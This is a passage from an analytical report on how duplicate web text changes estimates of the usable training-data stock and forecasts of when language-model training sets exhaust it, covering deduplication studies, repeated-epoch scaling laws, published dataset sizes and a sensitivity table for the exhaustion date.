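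*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides a second example, from a collection of state-media articles. The English articles came from a dataset deduplicated within snapshots. Keeping only the latest capture of each web address cut them from 79 million to 21 million, a 73% reduction, close to FineWeb's 71.5%. The articles in other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million, likely because their source had already been deduplicated across snapshots, as FineWeb2 had.

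A single snapshot can also understate the share of duplicates on the whole web, because it holds only about 1% as many pages as Google's index. If an article appears on two websites and the crawler picks pages at random, a snapshot that includes one copy has only about a 1% chance of including the other. A snapshot therefore misses most small clusters of duplicates, though it includes multiple copies from large ones. The crawler doesn't pick pages at random, so the effect is hard to measure, but FineWeb's 44% may not be an upper limit for the whole web.

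### Quality filters and copies

Forecasters usually discount for quality as well as for duplicates. Multiplying the two discounts is correct only if copies are as common in good text as in bad. Suppose a stock of 100 tokens contains 40 good ones, and deduplication would remove 50. Multiplying gives 100 × 40% × 50% = 20 tokens of distinct, good text. The true number depends on which tokens are copies:

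| | Good copies | Poor copies | Distinct good text | Distinct poor text | Result of multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies are mostly spam | 10 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Copies are mostly good pages | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

When copies are mostly spam, the quality filter removes many of them first, and the duplicate discount then deducts the same tokens again, making the estimate a third too low. This matches what RefinedWeb's developers found on the OSCAR collection, where filters removed far less text after deduplication. In Nemotron-CC, conventional filters removed 24% of the tokens from text that Su and colleagues had already deduplicated, while RefinedWeb's filters removed 51% from text that still had its copies. These figures also fit, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two teams used different filters.

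The opposite error is likely when copies come from a crawler revisiting the same page. In FineWeb's 2013 snapshot, the pages that reappeared in later crawls were better than those that did not. Penedo and colleagues used the text that survived strict deduplication as their example of poor text when they designed new quality filters. Quality selection also did not lower the duplicate share in FineWeb-Edu, which is 85% under the stricter standard and 80% under the looser one. Multiplying the two discounts may therefore leave too much text in a pool of many snapshots.

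A forecaster can avoid both errors by measuring one discount on text that has already gone through the other, or by starting from the amount that survives both. Strict deduplication and light filtering leave 4 to 4.4 trillion English tokens in Common Crawl. If 45% of the archive is in English, 9 to 10 trillion tokens remain across all languages. Epoch AI's stock for the indexed web is about four times its stock for Common Crawl, so the indexed web would hold 35 to 38 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. Replacing the 4 to 4.4 trillion with the Olmo researchers' 8 trillion gives about 70 trillion. Both results assume that pages outside Common Crawl are similar to those inside it, and both are below the 102 trillion that Epoch AI's central values imply if its stock contains no duplicates.

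## What is a duplicate worth if models train on the same text several times?

Developers can make up for part of the text that deduplication removes by training on the rest more often, but the gain shrinks with repetition. Training on a text a second or third time is worth nearly as much as training on new text, while a fiftieth time adds almost nothing. A duplicate adds one more repetition, so its value depends on how many times the model trains on that text in total.

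### The repeated-data law

The law behind Epoch AI's allowance for several epochs is based on experiments in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters on parts of C4, the older web dataset. In one group of experiments, they held computing power fixed and cut the amount of distinct text, so the models repeated it more. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had a loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, only 0.5% higher than one trained on a single pass over 178 billion tokens. With 44 epochs, the loss started to rise midway through training.

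They summarised the results in a formula:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass, so five epochs means R = 4. D', the number of effective tokens, is how many new tokens would have produced an equally good model in one pass. R* is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at 15.4 by fitting it to 182 of their runs.

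The formula assumes that each training pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and the fitted fraction is about 6%. The values of the passes then form a geometric series, and the exponential approximates its sum with a slight overestimate.

| Epochs | Total value, in epochs of new text | Value of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.80 |
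| 10 | 7.8 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |

The total never exceeds 1 + R*, or 16.4 times the distinct text, however long training continues.

Muennighoff and colleagues also tested strict deduplication. They deleted every document that shared a run of 100 characters with another, which cut the dataset from 178 billion tokens to 21 billion, and trained a model on the remainder for four epochs. Deduplication did not improve the model's average score on 19 language tasks. They found filtering more useful on a noisier dataset and recommended reserving it for such data.

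### From fifteen times to five

Villalobos and colleagues took a range of 3 to 15 times from the law, then cut the top to 5. They don't explain the 3, which probably comes from an alternative fit in the 2023 paper. In that fit, repeated data loses value but surplus model parameters do not, and R* is 2.9. If so, both ends of the original range are slightly too low, because R* doesn't count the first pass. Including it would give ceilings of 3.9 and 16.4.

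With R* at 15.4, a threefold gain in effective data takes 3.1 epochs, a fivefold gain takes 5.6 and a fifteenfold gain takes 38. Villalobos and colleagues say developers typically trained for one to four epochs. The allowance of 3 to 5 times therefore covers the upper end of that range and a little more.

### When half the stock is copies

Suppose a stock of 100 trillion tokens contains every text exactly twice, and a developer trains on it for five epochs. A forecaster who takes all the tokens to be distinct sets U to 100 trillion and R to 4:

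100 + 100 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−4/15.4)) = 452 trillion effective tokens

The model actually trains on 50 trillion distinct tokens ten times, so U is 50 trillion and R is 9. The run is worth 391 trillion effective tokens. Half the text is copies, but ignoring them makes the estimate only 16% too high.

If the forecaster removes the copies and still assumes five epochs, U is 50 trillion and R is 4, which gives 226 trillion. This is exactly half the first figure, but the training run is also smaller, because the model processes 250 trillion tokens instead of 500 trillion.

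The same calculation for the duplicate shares measured in Common Crawl datasets shows where the loss stops being small:

| Duplicate share | Copies stay in, five epochs | Copies removed, five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 452 trillion | 452 trillion |
| 25% | 431 trillion | 339 trillion |
| 50% | 391 trillion | 226 trillion |
| 90% | 158 trillion | 45 trillion |

In the middle column, the loss is small as long as each text is repeated far fewer than 15 times. The formula then gives roughly U × (1 + R), the total number of tokens the model processes, and copies don't change that total. At a duplicate share of 90%, the model trains on each text 50 times. The value is then close to its ceiling of 16.4 × U, so it shrinks almost in proportion to the amount of distinct text. In the last column, the value always shrinks in proportion to the amount of distinct text, because a fixed number of epochs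 multiplies every stock by the same factor.

Deduplication therefore increases the computing power needed more than it reduces the usable text, at least for moderate duplicate shares. A developer needs 12.4 epochs to get 452 trillion effective tokens from 50 trillion distinct ones. The model would process 619 trillion tokens, 24% more than if all 100 trillion had been distinct.

With Epoch AI's fixed multiplier for repeated training, a 50% duplicate share halves the effective stock of 395 trillion tokens. If developers trained on the deduplicated text for twice as many epochs, the effective stock would fall only to about 350 trillion. Removing all duplicates without raising the multiplier therefore underestimates the effective stock, unless something other than the amount of text, such as habit or cost, limits the number of epochs. Leaving duplicates in is a reasonable shortcut when they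 make up about half the text, but not when the pool combines many snapshots.

### Unevenly copied text

The 391 trillion estimate assumes that every text has the same number of copies. Muennighoff and colleagues tested only this case, because they always repeated the entire dataset. On the web, many pages have no copies, while some templates have hundreds of thousands.

Suppose instead that 45 trillion of the 50 trillion distinct tokens appear once and the other 5 trillion appear eleven times. The stock is still 100 trillion tokens, and half of it is still copies. After five epochs, the model has trained on the first group five times and on the second 55 times. If the law holds for each group separately, the run yields 283 trillion effective tokens, well below the 391 trillion from an even spread. Each further repetition of a token adds less than the one before, so an even spread yields the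 most effective tokens for any given duplicate share.

Strict deduplication is useful here even though it discards half the tokens. A developer who removes the copies and runs ten epochs gets 391 trillion effective tokens from the same amount of training.

Heavily repeated text may also actively harm a model, which the 2023 law cannot represent. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, who repeated 0.1% of the training data 100 times and got a significantly worse model, even though the repeated text made up only about a tenth of what it trained on. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) criticises that experiment for training every model on 300 billion tokens regardless of size, which gave the large models too little text and the small ones far too much. In its own experiments, which replay a chosen pool of documents exactly, repetition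 again harmed the models.

### How the 2023 law has held up

R* depends on how developers train. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on FineWeb, for up to 16 epochs. Fitting the 2023 formula to these runs gave an R* of 7.75, half the original value. It rose to 13.97 with stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and makes it harder for the model to memorise its training text. They got 23.8 on Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs after correcting the underlying law for training without repetition, which the 2023 team had fitted to another group's experiments.

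The example of 100 trillion tokens changes as follows, in trillions of effective tokens:

| Source of R* | R* | All distinct, five epochs | Half copies, five epochs | Half copies removed, five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 15.4 | 452 | 391 | 226 |
| The same runs, refitted | 23.8 | 468 | 425 | 234 |
| FineWeb, strong weight decay | 13.97 | 448 | 382 | 224 |
| FineWeb, standard weight decay | 7.75 | 412 | 316 | 206 |

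Leaving the copies in the stock lowers its value by 9% to 23%, so the conclusion for moderate duplicate shares holds under all four fits.

Lovelace and colleagues have a more serious objection, which is that the formula has the wrong shape. It lets repeated text become worthless, but in their runs the loss went up after many repeats, and it went up sooner for larger models. They propose a different law:

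Loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, and E, A, B, α, β and P are constants. The first three terms treat every repeat as new text. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the model's size relative to the distinct text. This law explained 95% of the variation among their multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 formula.

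For a model of a given size, hidden copies do more harm under this law. Training on 100 trillion distinct tokens five times gives an R/U of 4/100. If half of the 100 trillion tokens are hidden copies, R/U rises to 9/50 and the penalty is 4.5 times as large. Removing the copies and training on the remaining tokens for five epochs gives 4/50, which is twice the original penalty. Stronger weight decay cuts P by about 70%, which would offset most of the 4.5-fold increase.

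The new law also recommends fewer epochs as computing power grows. In one test with 500 million distinct tokens, the 2023 law recommended a model with 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the new one 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model predicted text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 19.3. If the same holds for the largest models, the upper end of Epoch AI's allowance is too high, and a forecaster should not expect extra epochs to make up for a strict count. But that is a long extrapolation, because the study's multi-epoch runs used at most 800 million distinct tokens, and the stock in a forecast is more than 100,000 times as large.

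### Repeating good text instead of adding worse text

A developer who runs short of good text can either repeat it or add text of lower quality. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. Their larger dataset was a recreation of RefinedWeb. The smaller one, DCLM-baseline, consists of the 10% of those documents that a quality classifier scores highest. When trained on the same total number of tokens, models that saw the smaller dataset ten times outperformed models that saw the larger one once, at several levels of computing power.

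The result depended on weight decay. These are the average scores on 22 tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline:

| Epochs | Default weight decay | Best of three settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Under the 2023 law, ten epochs are worth 7.8 epochs of new text, so the smaller set lost about a fifth of its effective tokens to repetition. Its higher quality more than made up for that loss. The result supports Epoch AI's method of discarding poor text first and then allowing for repetition. The comparison doesn't test deduplication, because the smaller set differs from the larger in quality.

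However, Fang and colleagues expect a couple of passes over the larger set to beat heavy repetition of the smaller one when text is much scarcer than computing power. Exhaustion forecasts concern that situation. As it approaches, developers would have reason to loosen their quality standards, which would enlarge the usable stock.

### Why datasets with copies do well in tests

Fang and colleagues also found a way around the main weakness of FineWeb's experiment, in which small samples contained few of the full dataset's copies. They drew samples that kept or dropped each group of copies as a whole, so that a sample of 138 billion tokens repeated texts about as heavily as the full 3.8 trillion. They then trained models with 7 billion parameters on this and other samples of the same size:

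| How they chose the sample from DCLM-baseline | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| Whole groups of copies | 34.1 |
| Random documents after strict deduplication | 41.7 |
| Random documents without deduplication | 44.4 |
| One copy of each text that has at least seven | 45.8 |

The model trained on whole groups scored 7.6 points lower than the one trained on deduplicated text, so the copies themselves did a lot of harm. Yet a model trained on random documents without deduplication scored higher than both. A random draw is more likely to pick a widely copied text than a rare one, and in this dataset the widely copied texts tended to be better. The last row supports this explanation, because its sample contains only texts that had many copies and keeps one copy of each.

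Copies in a leniently deduplicated dataset can therefore improve a short training run by giving good pages more weight. That advantage may disappear in a run that uses the whole dataset, because the model trains on every copy. The scores of such datasets in small experiments give good reason to expect that the texts surviving strict deduplication differ a lot in quality, but they do little to justify leaving copies in a stock that developers are expected to use up. A filter that kept only texts with at least seven copies, and one copy of each, removed over 96% of the documents.

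Strictly deduplicated data gave slightly better results when training repeated the data many times. After one epoch, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 55.0 when trained on ordinary DCLM-baseline and 53.3 when trained on a deduplicated version. After ten epochs, the scores were 49.0 and 49.5. The half-point lead is weak evidence, and the ordinary version still scored higher on a separate test of general knowledge.

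The share of duplicates also rises with the size of the pool. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of DCLM-baseline when they built it from a small part of Common Crawl, and 83% when they used 20 times as many crawl files. A forecaster who measures the share in a sample and applies it to a much larger pool will remove too few duplicates.

Some developers now remove copies and then repeat text deliberately. *K2-V2* (2025) describes how its developers searched for near-copies across 99 Common Crawl snapshots and a set of curated sources, then chose which texts to repeat, mainly to control how often the model sees each one. *FineWeb2* reports that putting some copies back, guided by the recorded cluster sizes, helped even in languages where deduplication had helped little or not at all. A forecast that matches this practice starts from a strictly deduplicated count and adds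 a separate allowance for epochs.

### How deduplication changes scaling laws

The calculations so far assume that distinct text is equally useful before and after deduplication. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested whether the scaling law itself changes. They prepared 23 versions of Common Crawl text and trained more than 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens. For each version they fitted the usual law:

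Loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Removing exact copies left 83% of the text and changed all the constants in the scaling law, including B and β in the loss term B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. B fell from 442 to 157, which lowers the loss. But β also fell, from 0.171 to 0.156, so the loss falls more slowly as developers add text.

Ardalani and colleagues project from the fitted curves that exact deduplication would reach the same loss with a hundredth of the computing power. Removing near-copies with a similarity of 0.7 or higher would reduce the requirement 300-fold. On these figures, a token in a strictly deduplicated stock is worth far more than one in a leniently deduplicated stock, so a forecaster who only subtracts the copies undervalues the remaining text.

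The direction is plausible, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The paper gives a 300-fold saving from removing near-copies, but it also puts that saving at ten times the saving from exact deduplication, which would make it 1,000-fold. The saving may depend on the loss at which one compares the curves. A bigger problem is the fitted value of E, the loss that would remain with unlimited text and parameters, which falls from 0.50 with copies to 0.05 without them. Muennighoff and colleagues used 1.87, and Lovelace and colleagues got 1.84. The studies measured loss on different texts, but a value near zero would mean that a large enough model trained on enough text could predict text almost perfectly. The projected savings come from extending these curves far beyond the scale of the training runs used to fit them.

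Exact deduplication hardly changed how fast the best dataset size grew with computing power. The scaling exponent was 0.68 before deduplication and 0.69 after it. Both are above the 0.5 that Epoch AI assumes, so demand for text could grow faster than in its projection based on computing power.

### Texts that share a meaning

Deduplication that compares wording leaves translations and paraphrases in the stock. Whether they count as duplicates may depend on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, took 1,000 documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu and altered them, for example by translating them into Chinese, French or German. They computed each text's gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. If two texts have the same gradient, training on one has much the same effect as training on the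 other.

In small models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents. The language of a text affected its gradients more than its meaning did. In more capable models, the gradients of a document and its translation were consistently closer. The similarity also increased during training, and larger models reached a given level in fewer steps.

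Kazdan and colleagues also tested how often texts with similar meanings occur. They turned all 192 million documents in the dataset into lists of numbers, as SemDeDup does, then drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour. Neighbours get closer in larger samples because there are more documents to choose from. Up to about a million documents, the distance shrank at the steady rate expected if meanings were spread evenly. Beyond 10 million, it shrank much faster. A collection of 44 million documents written by a language model departed from the expected rate at about a tenth of that size. This is a concern for forecasts that count on synthetic text to replace missing human text.

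Their formula for the effective sample size combines the two findings:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents in training, K is the effective number of distinct meanings, and ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how similar the gradients are for texts with the same meaning. Suppose a model trains on 4 billion documents with 1 billion equally common meanings. The effective sample, n_eff, is 2.9 billion documents if ρ is 0.1, 1.3 billion if ρ is 0.5, and 0.8 billion if ρ is 1. As n grows, n_eff approaches K/ρ, so the same stock provides fewer independent examples to a more capable model.

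n_eff is not a substitute for the effective tokens in the 2023 law. For exact copies (ρ = 1), the formula makes four readings of every document worth less than one, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues found that four epochs were worth about 3.7 epochs of new text. The results differ because n_eff measures how much independent information the gradients carry at one point in training, but a real model changes between readings and can learn more from the same text. K is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of all meanings, not a plain count of them, so a single template that makes up 1% of the documents limits K to 10,000.

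Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a worst case. They trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm increased with model size.

The design explains part of that pattern. Each model trained on text in proportion to its size, so the largest repeated a given pool about ten times as often as the smallest. Kazdan and colleagues tried a law in which only the ratio of training text to pool size matters, but it underestimated the damage for the largest run on the smallest pool. This suggests that model size also matters, as Lovelace and colleagues found.

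If the gradient results hold for the largest models, a count based on wording overstates the distinct text available to them, and the overstatement grows with each generation of models. A forecaster would then need a stricter duplicate rule for 2030 than for 2024. That rule can't yet be quantified from the evidence, because Kazdan and colleagues did not measure how many meanings the web contains or how large ρ is in a leading model. For now, a near-copy count is more likely to be too high than too low for future models.

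## Do the training-set sizes in these forecasts also include duplicates?

Some of the sizes include duplicates, because forecasters use the sizes that developers publish, and developers deduplicate their training data in different ways. Training sets have also grown much more slowly since 2025 than Epoch AI projected, which is a larger problem for the demand side of the forecasts.

### How Epoch AI projected demand

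For the 2022 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues took the historical trend from a database of more than 200 training sets. Language datasets had doubled in size every 15.8 months (interval 11.2 to 20.9), which is growth of 69% a year (49% to 110%). Their model caps demand at the stock, so demand rises quickly until it reaches the stock and then slows to the rate at which people write new text.

In the 2024 revision, the trend is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, which means doubling every 9.5 months. Villalobos and colleagues combined it with a second projection, based on computing power. It uses the same approximation as Nesov's estimates, C = 6 × N × D. Under the scaling law they used, a developer gets the best model for a given amount of computing power by training on 20 tokens per parameter, so N = D/20. Substituting this into the first formula gives:

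D = √(20/6 × C)

They estimated that training GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model at the time, took around 5 × 10^25 operations each, which implies about 13 trillion tokens per model. The historical trend leaves out both models because neither developer had published a dataset size. This probably matters little, since 13 trillion is close to the largest sizes other developers had published.

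The final demand line averages the two projections' probabilities, with equal weight, instead of their sizes. If the historical trend gives an 80% chance that training sets will still be below some size in a given year, and the computing projection gives 90%, the combined chance is 85%. The two projections agree closely until about 2030. After that, the computing projection grows more slowly because Villalobos and colleagues expect limits on chips, electricity and money.

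Developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining and consider five times the usual ratio reasonable. Training at that ratio with the same computing power takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much data and brings the exhaustion date forward by about a year. Discarding 55% of the stock as duplicates would reduce the ratio of stock to training-set size by the same factor.

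### What a published size counts

Epoch AI's definition of dataset size, which Our World in Data (2026) also uses, excludes repeated passes over the same data but doesn't specify how to treat duplicates. A published size therefore depends on what the developer removed before counting.

Meta removed a lot from the data for Llama 3. Its technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes three steps:

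- Meta kept only the newest version of the page at each web address.
- It searched for near-copies across the whole dataset with MinHash and removed them.
- It deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents.

This is strict deduplication, so the 15 trillion tokens should contain few near-copies of whole pages. But the total is well above the 4 to 8 trillion English tokens that strict deduplication leaves in Common Crawl, so Meta must have used other sources too, matched pages less aggressively, or counted some text more than once when setting the proportions of its training mixture.

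In a more recent example, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project that trains language models, pooled 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens and deduplicated them together. This removed 8% of the tokens (2.13 trillion) and 12% of the documents, so the discarded documents were shorter than average. Eight per cent is a small share given that, as Held notes, many of the datasets come from the same sources. The likely reason is that most of the text came from a few large organisations, such as the Allen Institute for AI and NVIDIA, which had already removed copies from their own collections. The remaining 23.1 trillion tokens include code and records of AI agents at work as well as human-written web text.

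The number of tokens a Marin model reads differs from the 23.1 trillion because the team chooses how often to sample different documents. It sorts them into 200 groups by topic and quality and decides how often to sample from each, so a model may read some documents many times and others never. If a developer publishes only the length of the training run in tokens, that number includes deliberate repeats like these.

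Epoch AI's running table of training sets seems to contain both kinds of count. It lists Galactica, a science model that Meta released in 2022, at 110 billion tokens and 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Galactica has 120 billion parameters, so by the formula above it read about 440 billion tokens, or four passes over the listed dataset. That entry leaves out the repeat passes, as the definition requires. The entry for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, probably doesn't. It lists 150 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as any other entry. The model uses about 5.1 billion parameters for each token, and the table lists 4.9 × 10^24 operations for its training. The same formula gives 160 trillion tokens, so the 150 trillion looks like an estimate worked backwards from the number of operations. Such an estimate counts every token the model processed, including repeats and any text it generated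 during later training.

The units vary too. Villalobos and colleagues put the training set of DBRX, a 2024 Databricks model, at 12 trillion tokens, but the table lists 9 trillion. The ratio is 0.75, a common conversion from tokens to words. Llama 3-70B is listed at 15 trillion in both places, so its entry must be in tokens. Mixing the two units can distort a comparison between models by about a third, more than the 8% that Marin's deduplication removed.

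| Model or dataset | Published size | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | 0.11 trillion | Dataset size, which the model read about four times |
| Llama 3-70B, 2024 | 15 trillion | Text after deduplication across the whole dataset |
| Qwen3-235B, 2025 | 36 trillion | Deduplication not recorded in Epoch AI's table |
| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | 150 trillion | Probably every token processed |
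| Marin's pool, 2026 | 25.25 trillion, or 23.1 trillion after cleaning | Text before and after deduplication across all sources |

### When the two counts differ

FineWeb's makers deduplicated it only within snapshots, and about 3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens would survive strict deduplication. If a developer trained on all of it, and a forecaster compared that training set with a strict count of the indexed web (about 36 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text), the forecast would count duplicates in the training set but not in the stock, and so overstate how much of the stock had been used.

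| Comparison | Stock | Training set | Ratio | Years until they meet, at 2.4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict stock, lenient training set | 36 trillion | 15 trillion | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Strict count of both | 36 trillion | 3 trillion | 12 | 2.8 |
| Lenient count of both, with equal duplicate shares | 180 trillion | 15 trillion | 12 | 2.8 |

The mismatched comparison makes the forecast exhaustion date almost two years earlier, because the training set appears to have used 42% of the available text when much of the set is repeated text. The last two rows agree because the training set and the stock have the same share of duplicates, which cancels out.

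Epoch AI's 2024 forecast probably errs in the other direction. It starts from Llama 3's training set, which was strictly deduplicated, but bases its stock estimate on Google's index, which keeps some near-copies. That makes the projected date somewhat too late. The introduction to Epoch AI's running table could lead readers to a larger error of the same kind. It compares training sets of tens of trillions of words with the "hundreds of trillions of words before filtering" in Common Crawl, and that raw total counts a page's text again each time Common Crawl revisits the page.

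Duplicate shares that are equal today may not stay equal. The duplicate share in Fang and colleagues' dataset rose from 33% to 83% when they used 20 times as many crawl files. If a developer enlarged a training set twentyfold with the same rise in duplication, and didn't remove the copies, the amount of distinct text would grow only fivefold. At the 2024 forecast's growth rate, a factor of 2.4 a year, a twentyfold increase takes 3.4 years, so distinct text would grow by a factor of only 1.6 a year. Published training-set sizes can therefore overstate how fast developers are using up the web, even if the sizes are accurate.

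Repeated passes create a similar problem. The effective stock of 395 trillion tokens allows for several epochs, but the historical trend follows dataset sizes, which don't include repeats. The projection from computing power is consistent with the effective stock, since D in the formula includes repeats. The two measures are the same for developers who make a single pass, but they differ once text gets scarce and developers start to repeat it. A training set that grew by 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's size would reach the 102 trillion tokens of distinct, good text behind the effective stock in mid-2026, and its growth from then until early 2028 would come from repetition.

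### Demand in 2025 and 2026

For a year, training sets grew at the rate predicted in the 2024 forecast. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 with 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Llama 3 had used twelve months earlier. Growth then nearly stopped, at least among models with published training-set sizes. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, used 16 trillion tokens, and Zhipu AI's GLM 4.5, released in August, used 23 trillion. In September 2026, Held put the range for recent open-weight models at 15 to 40 trillion. If the trend had continued from Qwen3, the largest would have used about 120 trillion by then.

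Every growth rate that Epoch AI has published overshoots. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, they give the following sizes for December 2026:

| Growth rate | Doubling time | Projected size, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 forecast | 15.8 months | 60 trillion |
| 2024 forecast | 9.5 months | 150 trillion |
| *AI in 2030* | 8.4 months | about 200 trillion |
| Running table | 6.4 months | about 470 trillion |

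The table's rate of 3.7 times a year is the least useful guide to the present, because its entries go back to 2010 and include long periods when datasets were small and easy to enlarge. Even the slowest rate, from 2022, gives a size 50% larger than the top of Held's range.

Open-weight models may not be typical, and the companies with the strongest models rarely publish dataset sizes. Anthropic has now given an indirect indication of its dataset sizes. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which is its models' loss before any later stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to OpenAI's publication of its own record in November. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's article also states that most Claude models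 released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records.

Epoch AI's formula turns this into a dataset size:

D = √(20/6 × 10^26) = 1.8 × 10^13

Under the formula's assumptions, a model trained with 10^26 operations would have about 900 billion parameters and be trained on 18 trillion tokens, only slightly more text than Llama 3 used. The 2024 forecast projected that training runs would reach 5 × 10^28 operations by the time text ran out in 2028. A run of that size would use 500 times as much computation and 22 times as much text.

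Training sets could be larger than 18 trillion tokens, because developers often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude models in the Opus 4 series were trained on about 60 tokens per parameter. He counts only the parameters used for each token, which in many recent models are a fraction of the total, and he expects such models to need a higher ratio. He also thinks that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10^26 operations, which is consistent with Kaplan's "most", and he assumes 3 × 10^26 for one of them.

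| Tokens per parameter | 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20, as in Epoch AI's formula | 18 trillion | 32 trillion |
| 60, Nesov's guess for Opus 4 | 32 trillion | 55 trillion |
| 100, Epoch AI's case of fivefold overtraining | 41 trillion | 71 trillion |

Two things lower these numbers again. According to backslashN, Anthropic's total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good answers instead of from human-written text. If that stage took half the operations, every number would shrink by 29%. The numbers also count tokens read, so a developer who made two passes over its text would need half as much distinct text.

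A range of roughly 15 to 70 trillion tokens is consistent with what developers of open-weight models report, and well below the forecasts. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the largest models of 2023 took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. If that figure had grown fourfold a year, the largest training runs of 2026 would take 3.2 × 10^27 operations and about 100 trillion tokens. Earlier in 2026, Nesov forecast that the year's largest model would need 160 trillion tokens. His new guesses imply about 55 trillion, which is less than the 100 trillion tokens of text he assumes developers have.

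Part of the explanation is that developers have found ways to improve models without more text. Radar Digital cites Kaplan's data, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also credits rapid progress in algorithms, which lets developers train better models with the same computing power.

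This doesn't rule out a return to faster growth. Radar Digital also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A loss curve can't show whether the improvement came from more text, more computing power or better methods, so OpenAI may be training on far more than 40 trillion tokens.

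If the largest training sets held 40 trillion tokens in September 2026, they had grown by about 50% a year since Llama 3. At that rate, they would reach Epoch AI's effective stock of 395 trillion tokens in 2032. If they returned to growing 2.4-fold a year, they would reach it in 2029.

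## How far does the exhaustion date move when the assumed duplicate share changes?

At the growth rate in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, removing copies from the estimated stock of text brings the exhaustion date forward by about 0.8 years if half of the stock is copies, and by 2.6 years if nine tenths is. These figures assume that the training sets contain no copies.

### Deriving the shift

Call the counted stock S and the largest current training set D. Each grows by a roughly constant factor a year, which forecasters express in orders of magnitude as g_S for the stock and g_D for training sets. The two are equal after t years, where:

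t = log10(S/D) / (g_D − g_S)

Now suppose that only a share s of the stock is distinct text, and only a share q of the training sets. The forecaster should compare s × S with q × D. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the correction becomes a separate term:

shift in years = log10(s/q) / (g_D − g_S)

A negative result means an earlier date. The numerator measures how differently copies inflate the two quantities, and is zero if they inflate both equally. The denominator is how fast training sets catch up with the stock. The result does not depend on S or D, so two forecasters who disagree about the size of the web can still agree on the shift.

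If half the stock is distinct and training sets contain no copies, the numerator is log10(0.5), or −0.30. Dividing by 0.38 gives a shift of −0.79 years. The Marin project found 8% copies when it pooled open datasets. If training sets contain that share, q is 0.92 and the shift shrinks to −0.70 years.

The exhaustion date shifts with the logarithm of the stock because training sets grow by a constant factor each year. At 2.4 times a year, they double every nine and a half months, so removing half the stock as duplicates makes exhaustion come nine and a half months earlier. Removing half of what remains moves the date earlier by the same amount again.

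### The sensitivity table

The simplest case has no copies in training sets (q = 1) and no growth in the stock. The date then comes earlier by this many years:

| Duplicate share of the stock | 0.38 orders of magnitude a year (2024 forecast) | Doubling each year | Doubling every 15.8 months (2022 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
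| 90% | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.4 |

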